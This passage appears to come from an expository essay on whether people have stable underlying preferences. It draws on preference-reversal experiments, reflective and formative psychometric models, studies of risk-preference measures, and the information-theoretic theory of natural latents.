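On average, people valued the $-bet at £18.32, but their choices implied a value of £6.55. For the P-bet, the figures were £8.87 and £8.18. So people overpriced both bets relative to their choices, whereas Tversky and colleagues had found that people underpriced the P-bet. The slider always started at zero, so a high starting number on the screen can't explain the overpricing, though people may have mentally started from the prize.

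A model with only one preference can still account for much of this. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016) present one in which each bet has a true utility that people follow when they choose. When people price a bet, they report that utility with random error, and they tend to overstate it for the $-bet. The errors produce reversals of both kinds, and the overstatement makes standard reversals much more common.

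The model also predicts that choices leading to reversals will be slower, because an error in a price is more likely to reverse the order of two bets if their utilities are close, and people generally take longer over close choices. In an experiment with 141 people, standard reversals involved slower choices than comparable cases in which people picked the P-bet and did not reverse. Non-standard reversals were slower under only one of the two payment schemes. In a second experiment, people ranked the bets instead of pricing them. Reversals still involved slower choices, but standard reversals became rare. Since the choice task had not changed, this is good evidence that asking for prices in money causes much of the asymmetry.

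Loomes and Pogrebna found that most people who reversed picked the P-bet every time. This is compatible with the slow choices if overpricing is often large enough to overturn a clear preference and even more likely to overturn a weak one.

In *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, Collins and James (2015) gave participants an amount of cash and asked what chance of winning a prize would be just as good, instead of asking for a ranking. Suppose Ana says that a 20 per cent chance of $40 is as good as $5, and that a 50 per cent chance of $12 is as good as $4. If she has one ranking, she should pick the first gamble over the second. Scale compatibility predicts fewer reversals here, because participants no longer answer with an amount of money.

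When the 60 participants answered with dollar prices, they made standard reversals in 45.0 per cent of cases and non-standard ones in 2.7 per cent. When they answered with probabilities, the rates were 17.0 and 10.3 per cent. Collins and James compared these rates with a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy, in which people have a single set of utilities but choose with some randomness. Fitted to each participant, the model predicted about 20 per cent of each kind for dollar prices, far from the observed rates. For probabilities, it predicted 22.9 and 9.6 per cent, which is much closer. Collins and James conclude that the units of the answers explain the excess of standard reversals and that random choice explains the remaining reversals.

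Their result supports the compatibility account better than it supports the claim that probability answers are accurate. Because the experimenters had set the cash amounts, each pair of bets in the probability version could produce only one of the two kinds of reversal, which makes comparing the two kinds less informative than usual. Participants also broke basic rules of consistency more often when answering with probabilities than with dollar prices. Collins and James point out that two methods can agree more often without either being more rational.

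### Payments at different times

Li and Loomes returned to the delayed payments and doubted the diagnosis made by Tversky and colleagues. Tversky and colleagues could diagnose a reversal only if the sum they had fixed in advance fell between the two prices. In their study of delayed payments, 104 of the 296 reversals met this condition. They attributed 57 of the 104 to overpricing the later payment and 16 to intransitivity, but nobody could tell whether the other 192 reversals had similar causes.

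The method was also bound to miss some intransitive choices. Suppose that Ana usually picks the earlier payment over the later one, but her choices between each payment and immediate cash imply that the earlier one is worth £875 to her and the later one £925. Her choices are intransitive, because she would also take the later payment over £900 and £900 over the earlier payment. Now suppose she overprices both, putting the earlier payment at £1,150 and the later one at £1,250. The method considers her case only if the fixed sum is between those prices, such as £1,200. She would take £1,200 over either payment, so the method would conclude that she overpriced the later payment and that her choices were transitive.

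Li and Loomes asked repeated questions, as in the gambling experiments, about a choice between £1,600 in a year and a half and £2,500 in five years. Of the 102 people who gave usable answers, 47 made standard reversals and one made a non-standard reversal when they stated the values themselves. When the values were inferred from their choices, 38 still made standard reversals and two made non-standard ones. That is 39 per cent of people, compared with only 7 per cent in Loomes and Pogrebna's main experiment with values inferred in the same way. Ignoring differences in value of £25 or less reduced the numbers to 29 and one.

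This finding is harder to reconcile with a single preference than the results for gambles, because it doesn't depend on prices. No ranking of the two payments and the cash sums fits what these people chose most often. The payments were hypothetical, though, and Li and Loomes tested only one pair.

Their data also give a reason not to assume that choices are right and prices wrong. The average values inferred from choices imply that people would want a return of 49 per cent a year to wait for the earlier payment and 23 per cent for the later one. Stated values imply 18 and 11 per cent, closer to the returns people accept in other economic decisions. "Overpricing" in these studies means only pricing higher than one's choices imply.

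### Keeping the other bet in mind

People compare the bets when they choose, but they usually price each one alone. If they neglect the odds when pricing because they have nothing to compare them with, reminding them of the other bet should reduce reversals. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, tested this with 325 people in Madrid and Montpellier. One pair of bets was a 29 in 30 chance of winning €8 and a 10 in 30 chance of €24.

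In the baseline condition, people chose between the two bets in a pair and priced each one in immediate succession, and they made standard reversals on 13.9 per cent of pairs. A second group did 40 seconds of mental arithmetic between tasks, to push the first task out of their minds, and made them on 16.1 per cent, which was not significantly different. A third group drew each bet and wrote down their answers so that they could look back. They should have reversed least, but they made standard reversals on 19.4 per cent of pairs, significantly more than the baseline group.

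The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 16 percentage points or more, which is larger than the whole baseline rate. It could easily have missed a moderate reduction, although the rise among people with written records makes a large one unlikely.

The reversals were also less lopsided than usual. Across all conditions, 17.1 per cent of pairs produced standard reversals and 7.0 per cent produced non-standard ones. Noisy pricing alone produced similar rates, 17.5 and 7.5 per cent, in the example with the P-bet and the $-bet. Two-thirds of the participants made no standard reversals, and 14 people made a quarter of them. These reversals may have a different cause from the one that led most of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants to overprice the £50 bet.

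### How much a single preference can explain

A reversal can't refute the claim that people have one underlying preference if we can assume any bias we like. Whatever choices Ana makes and prices she states, we can say that each price is the bet's true value to her plus an error that depends on the question. The claim becomes testable only when someone says in advance what the error should look like. Scale compatibility does this by implying that the error should be larger for bets with larger prizes and should shrink when people don't answer in money. Both predictions have done well for gambles. The evidence therefore counts against a single ranking that people report with only random errors, but not against one they report with a predictable bias.

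Some of Loomes and Pogrebna's results are hard to explain even with the biased version. If everyone added roughly the same error, people whose choices implied a high value for the $-bet would also state high prices for it. But the rank correlation between implied values and stated prices was only 0.165, where 1 would mean that both put people in the same order. Yet the prices people gave for two different $-bets had a correlation of 0.915. So people have a stable way of setting prices, which differs a lot from person to person and has little to do with how they choose. A single preference could still lie underneath, but we could learn very little about it from the prices. It seems at least as natural to say that people construct a price from the prize by a rule of their own.

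Behaviourists can't avoid the problem by ignoring stated prices, because a price can commit someone to a choice. Under the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak method, someone who prices the £50 bet at £18 has committed herself to keeping it if the offer is £11. If we instead ask her to choose between the bet and £11, she will probably take the money, as people did 85 per cent of the time. If we count her commitment as a choice, she would choose the bet over £11 in one circumstance and £11 over the bet in another, so on Clarke's definition she is indifferent between them. The same is true of any sum between about £7 and £18. She is therefore indifferent between the bet and £8, and between the bet and £17, but she prefers £17 to £8, so her preferences are not transitive. As with the epidemic, a behaviourist could count the two ways of asking as different options, but people would then have a separate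 ranking for each.

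## Reflective and formative models of preference

In the last set of experiments, the prices people stated for a bet had little to do with the value their repeated choices implied. Psychologists who write questionnaires have a similar problem when two of their questions disagree. They have to decide whether the answers are signs of one underlying thing or separate things they have chosen to add up, and they have an equation for each case. We can use these equations to work out what we should see if Ana's choices, prices and ratings all come from one preference. Researchers have already collected the data for one kind of preference, the willingness to take risks.

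### Thermometers and social status

The observables that people use to measure a latent variable are its *indicators*. Suppose three thermometers hang in Ana's office kitchen. The temperature ξ causes the three readings x₁, x₂ and x₃, and we can write each of them as

xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ.

The *loading* λᵢ is how much a reading rises when the temperature rises by one unit. The error δᵢ is unrelated to the temperature and to the errors of the other thermometers. A model like this, in which the latent variable causes its indicators, is a *reflective model*.

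Now suppose a sociologist scores people's socioeconomic status from their income, schooling and occupation. A pay rise improves someone's status, but her status doesn't rise first and then cause the pay rise. In a *formative model*, the indicators make up the latent variable:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ.

The γs are weights, and the residual ζ is the part of status that the three indicators don't capture. Some researchers leave the residual out, which makes status simply an index. Edwards and Bagozzi (2000), in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures*, found that researchers knew how to estimate both models but had few criteria for choosing between them.

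The models differ, first, in whether the indicators have to correlate. Suppose we measure everything from its average, in units that give the temperature and each reading a variance of 1. If we multiply two readings together and average over many occasions, the terms containing errors average out to zero, which leaves

correlation of x₁ and x₂ = λ₁λ₂.

Two thermometers with loadings of 0.95 therefore have a correlation of 0.90, while two bad ones with loadings of 0.3 have a correlation of 0.09. With three thermometers, we can estimate how good each one is without observing the temperature, because λ₁² = r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between xᵢ and xⱼ. The readings are also independent once we know the temperature. Psychologists call this *local independence*, and the theory of natural latents has a similar condition called mediation.

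The formative equation puts no such restriction on income and schooling. They tend to go together, but the sociologist's score would be just as well defined if they didn't. Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox stressed this difference in 1991. Edwards and Bagozzi warn that it permits only tentative conclusions about which model applies, since formative indicators may happen to correlate and poor reflective ones may not.

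Removing an indicator also affects the two kinds of model differently. If each thermometer is typically wrong by 0.6 degrees, the average of three is typically wrong by 0.35 and the average of two by 0.42. Removing one makes the estimate less accurate, but it still estimates the same temperature. If the weights for status are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for schooling and 0.2 for occupation, a lecturer with average income, schooling two units above average and an occupation one unit above scores 0.8. A builder with income two units above average, schooling one unit below and an average occupation scores 0.7. If the sociologist drops schooling, the score measures something different, and the builder now ranks above the lecturer, with 1.0 to her 0.2.

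Finally, someone could interfere with an indicator. If Ana breathes on one thermometer, its reading goes up while the temperature and the other two readings stay the same. If she turns on the heating, all three go up. But if an employer raises someone's pay, her status rises by γ₁ times the increase, even though her schooling doesn't change. Nobody can raise her status without changing her income, schooling, occupation or something in the residual. In *Formative and Reflective Models*, Stenner, Burdick and Stone think no evidence is more important for defining a latent variable than its causal relationship with its indicators, and complain that researchers often fit a model without asking what causes the variation they detect.

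### Does the latent variable have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that anyone who uses a reflective model is committed to the latent variable being real. Suppose a psychologist says that "intelligence" is only a name for the total score on a test. Then a test made of questions a and b measures one variable, and a test made of b and c measures a different one. A test with all three questions couldn't measure a single variable, although a reflective model with one latent variable assumes that it does.

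They also argue from the possibility of error. Suppose a tester concludes from two scores that John is more intelligent than Jane. The model implies that this conclusion could be wrong, and even lets us calculate the probability that it is. But the tester can be wrong only if there is a fact about who is more intelligent. Similarly, the mentalist thinks a machine could predict all of Ana's picks and still be wrong about what Ana wants.

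This shows what a user of the model assumes, but the assumption may be false. Borsboom and colleagues emphasise that a good fit doesn't prove that a latent variable exists. In one demonstration, people tossed coins, and their results, treated as answers to test questions, fitted a standard reflective model perfectly. A model with five continuous personality factors implies the same correlations as one that sorts people into six types, so the correlations can't show which model is right, or whether either is.

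Some psychometricians conclude that latent variables are only summaries of interesting patterns in data. Borsboom and colleagues think that someone who takes this view still has to explain what an estimate is an estimate of. An economist who treats a utility function as a summary of choices could answer that the function estimates what people would choose on unobserved occasions. This answer is reasonable, but it works only to the extent that there are stable facts about what people would choose.

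Borsboom and colleagues think that formative models don't need the latent variable to be real. Edwards and Bagozzi think that socioeconomic status is real, and that the usual formative model misdescribes its causes. The number a person enters on a survey form is a fallible record of her schooling, and the schooling, rather than the number, helps to give her status, so they think the model should have a reflective part as well. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, defend what they call a minority view, that indicators can directly affect a latent variable. So a formative model doesn't by itself commit anyone to treating the latent variable as a fiction.

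### Where the three notions of preference fit

The reflective model suits mentalism best. Let ξ be how much more Ana likes tea than coffee. Her indicators could be how often she picks tea, how much more she would pay for it and how much higher she rates it. If her preference causes all three, they should rise and fall together. We could drop the ratings and still measure the same preference. If the office switched to a much worse tea, all three should fall, whereas telling Ana that tea is expensive in the shops might raise only the extra amount she would pay.

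The fit isn't exact. A preference relation ranks many options, while ξ is a single number. Ana's beliefs also affect her choices, so a full model would need another latent variable for what she thinks is in the pots. And the errors may not be independent. If people set prices by looking mainly at the prize, as in the experiments on preference reversals, then the prices of two bets with large prizes will share an error:

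price = λξ + κz + δ,

where z is a person's tendency to follow the prize and κ is how strongly it affects the price. Two prices could then have a high correlation even if λ were close to zero. This is one way to explain why people who stated a high price for one long-shot bet also did so for the other, although their choices implied something different.

Behaviourism is closer to the formative model, because it holds that choices make up a preference rather than result from it. Leaving out some of Ana's choices can therefore change what she prefers, and changing her choice changes her preference by definition. But revealed preference is a rule for summarising choices, not a weighted sum. A weighted sum exists whatever the numbers are, while an inconsistent set of purchases may fit no ranking. The axioms require choices to be consistent with each other, but the formative model places no such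 requirement on income and schooling. The formative model's residual also has no obvious place in behaviourism, since nothing is left over if a preference is just a pattern of choices. Edwards and Bagozzi would add that a pattern is not distinct from the things that make it up, so choices define a preference rather than cause it.

Behaviourists also tend to use reflective equations in practice. An economist who assumes that Ana picks the drink with the higher utility nine times in ten is using a model in which a latent variable produces choices with some error. He estimates the utility the same way a mentalist would, even if he says it is only a device for predicting what she would do.

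A constructed preference doesn't fit either model well. Edwards and Bagozzi discuss attitudes that people form only because a researcher asks about them. They argue that the recorded answer still reflects an attitude, because the question comes first, then the attitude, then the answer. This is right, but if each way of asking produces its own attitude, we need a different ξ for each method, and there may be no single preference behind the answers.

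On the weaker versions of constructivism, the separate attitudes share ingredients. Suppose people differ in how much they care about saving lives and, independently and to the same degree, in how much they care about saving money. Suppose also that choosing gives these concerns weights of 4 and 1, while pricing gives them weights of 1 and 4. Across people, the correlation between the two kinds of answer would then be

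(4 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (4² + 1²) = 8/17, or about 0.47.

So methods that combine the same ingredients in quite different ways should still agree a fair amount, unless noise hides the agreement. If two methods hardly agree at all, they are more likely to be using different ingredients.

### Thirty-nine measures of risk-taking

Economists and psychologists have long used different methods to measure people's willingness to take risks, often assuming that all of them measure the same thing. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested this assumption with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, who each spent a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin. Of the 39 measures, 22 came from questionnaires, with questions such as whether someone is generally a risk-taking person. Nine came from choice tasks, such as picking between lotteries,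 nearly all played for real money. The other eight were reports of risky activities, including smoking, drinking and gambling.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later pooled data from long-running studies around the world. Its analysis of agreement between measures covered 356 measures and about 460,000 people. The table gives the average correlations from both studies. Frey and colleagues adjusted theirs for age, sex and city.

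| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires with one another | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Reports of activities with one another | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Choice tasks with one another | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Questionnaires with choice tasks | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |

These correlations are low. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a study of three measures of attitudes to uncertainty, cites 0.5 as the usual minimum correlation between two measures meant to capture the same thing. But the averages include pairs of questions about very different matters, such as investing and drug use, and there is no reason to expect the answers to those to agree closely.

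The last row is the most informative because it tests a prediction of the reflective model. If a single factor lay behind all of Frey and colleagues' measures, a correlation of 0.20 between two typical questionnaires would mean that each had a loading of about 0.45, since 0.45² ≈ 0.20. For the choice tasks, a correlation of 0.08 gives a loading of about 0.28. The correlation between a questionnaire and a task should then be 0.45 × 0.28, or about 0.13, twice what Frey and colleagues found. The same calculation for the pooled data gives 0.29, compared with 0.1 or less. These rough figures suggest that something besides one common willingness to take risks makes the questionnaires correlate with each other.

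Frey and colleagues allowed for this by fitting a model with a general factor, R, that could affect every measure, and seven narrower factors that each affected only some measures. Together, the factors accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in people's scores. R accounted for 61 per cent of that, or about 19 per cent of the total. Similar models of intelligence tests account for about half of the variation.

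The general factor, R, accounts for much of what people say about their willingness to take risks in different parts of life, and it extends to reports of their actual behaviour, such as smoking. It accounts for little or nothing in the choice tasks. One of the narrower factors captured what several lottery tasks shared, but the tasks had little else in common. When Frey and colleagues kept only the best-fitting measures, none of the 13 that remained was a choice task.

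R was also stable. When 109 people returned after six months, the correlation between their old and new positions on R was 0.85. The correlation averaged 0.68 for single questionnaire measures, 0.65 for reports of activities and 0.46 for choice tasks.

Smoking is a choice too, and a behaviourist can point out that R covers it, so these results don't establish that what people say is a better guide to their preferences than what they choose. The laboratory tasks may be a poor sample of people's choices, because their stakes are small and their rules unfamiliar. The reports of smoking and drinking are also self-reports, so R could partly reflect how people like to describe themselves. Frey and colleagues answer this by pointing to research on impulsivity, where people's self-descriptions correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for laboratory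 tasks. This is good evidence that self-descriptions are informative, though it concerns a related trait.

### Why the choice tasks disagree

People may use different strategies in different tasks. A second paper from the Basel-Berlin Risk Study, by Pedroni and colleagues in 2017, tested this by fitting models of decision-making to the choice data. If someone were equally averse to losses in two tasks that looked nothing alike, this might show up in the models' parameters. But the parameters were hardly more consistent than the choices. People's strategies differed greatly, but not systematically. The results held after the researchers allowed for measurement error and numeracy.

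Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students in Innsbruck four common tasks. In one, a student collects boxes worth €0.50 each from a set of 100, knowing that one box contains a "bomb" that wipes out her earnings from the task. Collecting k boxes gives her €0.50 × k with a probability of (100 − k)/100, so stopping at 50 gives the highest average payoff. In another, she picks one of six coin tosses, which range from a certain €9 to an even chance of €24 or nothing. Holzmeister and Stefan worked out what each choice implied about a student's aversion to risk, assuming a standard utility function. For any two tasks, the results agreed less than half of the time, much as if each student had drawn her answers at random from everyone's choices in each task.

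But the students knew they were taking more risk in some tasks than in others, since their own judgments of how risky their choices were varied in line with the choices. Holzmeister and Stefan therefore doubt that we should call the students inconsistent, because the students may have wanted to take more risk in one task than in another, as a strong constructivist would expect. They also point out that in all these experiments, we can't test whether preferences are stable across methods without assuming procedure invariance, and vice versa. So when two tasks give different results, we can't tell from the data alone which assumption to give up.

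In a press release carried by the German science news service idw, Ralph Hertwig, who worked on both Basel-Berlin papers, accepted that the tasks don't measure risk preference across situations. He thought researchers needed to better understand what the tasks do measure.

Noise is the other obvious explanation. If two measures each contain random error, the correlation between them will be lower than the correlation between the things they measure. To correct for this, we divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation that isn't error. With the average retest reliabilities from Frey and colleagues, the correlation between questionnaires and tasks rises from 0.06 to 0.06/√(0.68 × 0.46), or about 0.11. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, the correlations rose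 substantially, but the gap between questionnaires and tasks remained.

Economists have developed better corrections that use repeated measurements. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) reran three classic experiments using repeated surveys of Caltech students, who were paid according to their answers. They found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for measurement error. So a low correlation between two tasks is weak evidence that people have two different preferences, unless someone has also measured how noisy the tasks are.

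The pooled data make this more pressing for the choice tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate an average reliability of 0.61 for questionnaires and only 0.25 for tasks. Correcting the average correlation between two tasks for this unreliability gives 0.20/0.25 = 0.8, which would mean that the tasks agree quite well once noise is removed. The same correction for a questionnaire and a task gives at most about 0.26. These calculations combine averages from different sets of data, and the reliabilities come from people tested months or years apart, so they may overstate how noisy a single session is. In the analysis by Bagaïni and colleagues, reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, compared with 11 per cent for whether the two measures concerned the same area of life and 7.5 per cent for whether they were of the same type.

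Noise might therefore explain much of the disagreement among monetary choice tasks, but it doesn't explain why questionnaires and tasks disagree. These results are hard to reconcile with a single willingness to take risks that causes both kinds of answer. A reflective model fits much better when it covers only the questionnaires and reported activities.

No pattern of correlations among the measures would refute a formative model. A researcher could add up people's scores on all 39 measures and call the total risk preference. But she would have to choose the weights, and weights chosen to predict who becomes an entrepreneur would give a different total from weights chosen to predict who smokes. The sociologist David Heise made this point about formative variables in general in 1972. Such a total might be useful, but there would be little reason to think it measured what any of the 1,507 people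 preferred.

### Differences between people and states within a person

R is a factor that ranks people, including Ana, by their willingness to take risks. The correlations don't show that Ana has a certain amount of R inside her that causes her answers, and there are simple cases in which that claim would be false.

Suppose people vary equally in three unrelated traits: love of excitement (a), indifference to health (b) and indifference to money (c). Skiing off-piste depends on a + b, smoking heavily on b + c, and betting on horses on a + c. Any two activities share one of their two traits, so every pair has a correlation of 0.5. A reflective model with one factor and loadings of √0.5 (about 0.71) reproduces all three correlations exactly. A researcher might call the factor risk preference, but no single trait affects all three activities, and nothing in anyone's mind corresponds to the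 factor.

The pattern within a person can even be the opposite of the pattern between people. Suppose each person has a usual level of risk-taking, m, which has a variance of 4 across people. Someone who spends more time than usual betting on a given weekend has less time for skiing, so her betting is m + e and her skiing is m − e, where e varies from weekend to weekend with a variance of 1. If we survey many people on one weekend, betting and skiing have a correlation of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. If we follow Ana for a year, the correlation is −1. From the survey, we would expect Ana to ski more on weekends when she bets more, but she skis less.

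Borsboom and colleagues argue that a model fitted to many people supports only the claim that somebody less intelligent than Einstein would have scored lower on an intelligence test, not the claim that Einstein himself would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. A step-by-step account of how Einstein solves a number puzzle would include perception, memory, trying out rules and a sudden insight, but not intelligence. Two people with the same level of intelligence may also fail a question for different reasons, one because he can't remember the patterns and the other because he can't rotate shapes in his head. Temperature is different, because the same process produces every thermometer reading.

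A difference in height has the same effect whether it is between two people or between one person with and without platform shoes. Einstein could have reached a higher shelf in platform shoes, just as a taller person could. Borsboom and colleagues think that some psychological variables may be like this, such as mood, anxiety and perhaps some attitudes, but researchers have to show it in each case. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues in which different people had different numbers of factors behind their answers. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the whole group very well, even when it was wrong for most of its members.

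The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within people. If Ana and her colleague Ben answer differently because they differ in boldness, it seems that Ana would have answered differently had she been as bold as Ben. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that Weinberger had made clear how strong these models' assumptions are. Someone who wants to call R a cause can accept that it acts within people and look for evidence of that. Otherwise, she can treat R as a description of how people differ. Godman (2024), in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, sees a dilemma here for psychology as a whole, because factors based on differences between people can be good for classifying and predicting but conflict with the common view that psychological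 kinds belong to individual persons.

R's stability over six months doesn't settle the question. A retest correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, so it would still be 1 if everyone became much more cautious by the same amount. If R never changed within a person, it couldn't explain why Ana is bolder on some days than on others, though it might still help explain why she is usually bolder than Ben.

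Researchers would have to study Ana herself to find out whether she has a preference that causes her answers. They could ask her to choose, price and rate drinks on many days, and see whether her answers rise and fall together. They could then change something that ought to affect how much she likes tea, such as its quality, while keeping the questions the same. If her choices, prices and ratings all changed, that would be good evidence that a single state causes them. If only her ratings changed, a reflective model that fitted a thousand other people would be little help in deciding what to serve her.

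## Natural latents: mediation and redundancy

Two psychologists could agree about every answer people are likely to give and still disagree about whether five personality factors or six types of people explain the answers. This is another case of underdetermination, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two minds in this position must still share a variable.

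Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent also has a latent variable that accounts for any connection between the observables, but the two latent variables may look nothing alike. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Alice and Bob predict a long list of numbers. Alice thinks the numbers are rolls of a biased die, and her latent variable is the bias, meaning the chance of each face. Bob predicts the numbers equally well with a large neural network that has no part labelled "bias". Alice wants to be sure, without looking inside the network, that Bob's latent variable determines hers, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

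### Entropy

*Entropy* measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a variable. If its possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The entropy of a fair coin toss is 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

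Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room and sends Bob a report that is wrong one time in ten. Bob's uncertainty about the toss is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it, the same as for the nine-in-ten coin. The remaining 0.47 bits is the *conditional entropy* of the toss given the report, written H(toss | report). The difference of 0.53 bits is their *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning either one reduces uncertainty about the other. If H(Y | X) is zero, knowing X leaves no uncertainty about Y, so Y is a function of X.

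### The two conditions

Consider a sealed container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in a small region at one end, and X₂ the same for a small region at the other end.

A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if the observables are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Reflective models make the same assumption about their indicators. If we don't know the temperature of the gas, fast molecules at one end lead us to expect fast molecules at the other. Once we know the temperature, we learn practically nothing more about the molecules at one end by observing those at the other.

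Λ satisfies *redundancy* if we can work it out from either observable alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature comes very close to this, because we can estimate it precisely from the molecules at either end.

A *natural latent* is a latent variable that satisfies both conditions. Real examples usually satisfy them only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable falls short. With two observables, the mediation error is the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ given Λ. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂). Both errors are tiny for the temperature of a gas.

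Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A complete record of the molecules at one end satisfies mediation, but nobody could reconstruct it from the other end. We can almost always tell from either end whether the gas is above 50 degrees, but that variable doesn't satisfy mediation, because if we measured 90 degrees at one end, we would still expect 90 rather than 60 at the other. So mediation requires a latent variable to contain enough information, and redundancy prevents it from containing too much.

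### Why one agent's variable determines the other's

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. To see why, suppose that Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation, and that either end of the container always shows whether the gas is hot or cold. Suppose also that, given some value of Bob's variable, the gas is hot with probability p. The two ends are independent given that value, so the first end shows that the gas is hot while the second shows that it is cold with probability p(1 − p). But the ends always agree, so this probability must be zero, which means that p is 0 or 1. Bob's variable therefore determines whether the gas is hot.

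So if Alice's latent variable is natural, every variable that satisfies mediation, including Bob's, determines it. Her variable also determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. If Bob's variable is natural too, each determines the other, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to Bob's network. Suppose a researcher finds a group of activations, the numbers a network computes internally, that mediates between the first hundred numbers on the list and the next hundred. Alice knows that these activations encode the bias of her die, perhaps along with other things. If the researcher instead finds activations that anyone could estimate from either hundred alone, the bias must determine them, though they may contain less information than the bias. For example, they might encode only how often the die shows a one or a two.

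Wentworth and Lorell also prove a second theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and both of their latent variables satisfy mediation. Then Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers if and only if hers is natural.

We have already seen that a natural latent is sufficient. It is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. X₁ satisfies mediation, since X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ as well. Being a function of each is the redundancy condition.

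This argument depends on allowing Bob to be very unhelpful. If Alice knew enough about him to rule out a latent variable that merely copies one observable, a weaker condition might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell accordingly describe their conditions as the most general "absent further constraints".

### When a natural latent exists

If Λ satisfies redundancy exactly, f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), so some feature of the first observable always matches a feature of the second. Wentworth and Lorell call this a *deterministic constraint*. If Λ also satisfies mediation exactly, the observables are independent given the value of the matching feature. Conversely, any matching feature whose value makes the observables independent is an exact natural latent.

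For example, suppose two packs of cards are identical except that one has red backs and the other blue. Someone tosses a coin to choose a pack, draws a card, puts it back, shuffles and draws again. The backs of the two cards always match, and once we know their colour, the face of one card gives no information about the face of the other. The colour is therefore an exact natural latent.

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) uses results from the 1970s to show that exact natural latents are very fragile. Gács and Körner studied how much information two people can extract if each sees one variable and they must be certain of getting the same result. The documentation for dit, an information theory package, presents this as a game in which isolated players try to write down the same symbol. In the card example, both players can write down the colour, which has an entropy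 of 1 bit. Suppose that one time in a hundred, a second coin toss decides the colour of the second card's back. The colours still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but the players can be certain of matching only if they write the same symbol whatever they see, so the amount they can extract drops from 1 bit to zero.

Allowing approximation solves this problem. The colour of the first card still satisfies mediation exactly, and the second card leaves only about 0.045 bits of uncertainty about that colour.

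### Two batches of coin flips

Approximation is useful only if small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell prove that they do. If Λ has a mediation error of ε₁ and Λ′ has a redundancy error of ε₂, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin that could have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

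The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median comes close to satisfying redundancy, because the two batches nearly always have the same median. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the medians may differ, and there is substantial uncertainty, only when the bias is within about 0.03 of a half. This has a probability of about 0.06. The uncertainty is then up to 1 bit, so the redundancy error should be around 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

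By the theorem, the bias determines the median of the first batch to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The factor of 2 allows for errors in recovering the median from both batches, but the first batch determines its own median exactly. Counting only the error from the second batch lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits, so the theorem's bound is valid but loose.

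Carol's median is not itself a natural latent, because it doesn't satisfy mediation. If we know only that most of the flips were heads, the bias could be 0.55 or 0.95, and we could still learn a lot about the second batch from the first.

### Grouping observations into blocks

Carol's example also depends on treating 1,000 flips as one observable. Suppose we want to know whether the coin favours heads. After one flip that lands heads, the probability that the coin favours heads is three-quarters, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is about 0.13 bits after 100 flips and about 0.04 after 1,000. If each flip were a separate observable, redundancy would fail badly, because we learn little from any single flip. Grouping the flips reduces the redundancy error without affecting mediation, since the blocks are still independent once we know the bias.

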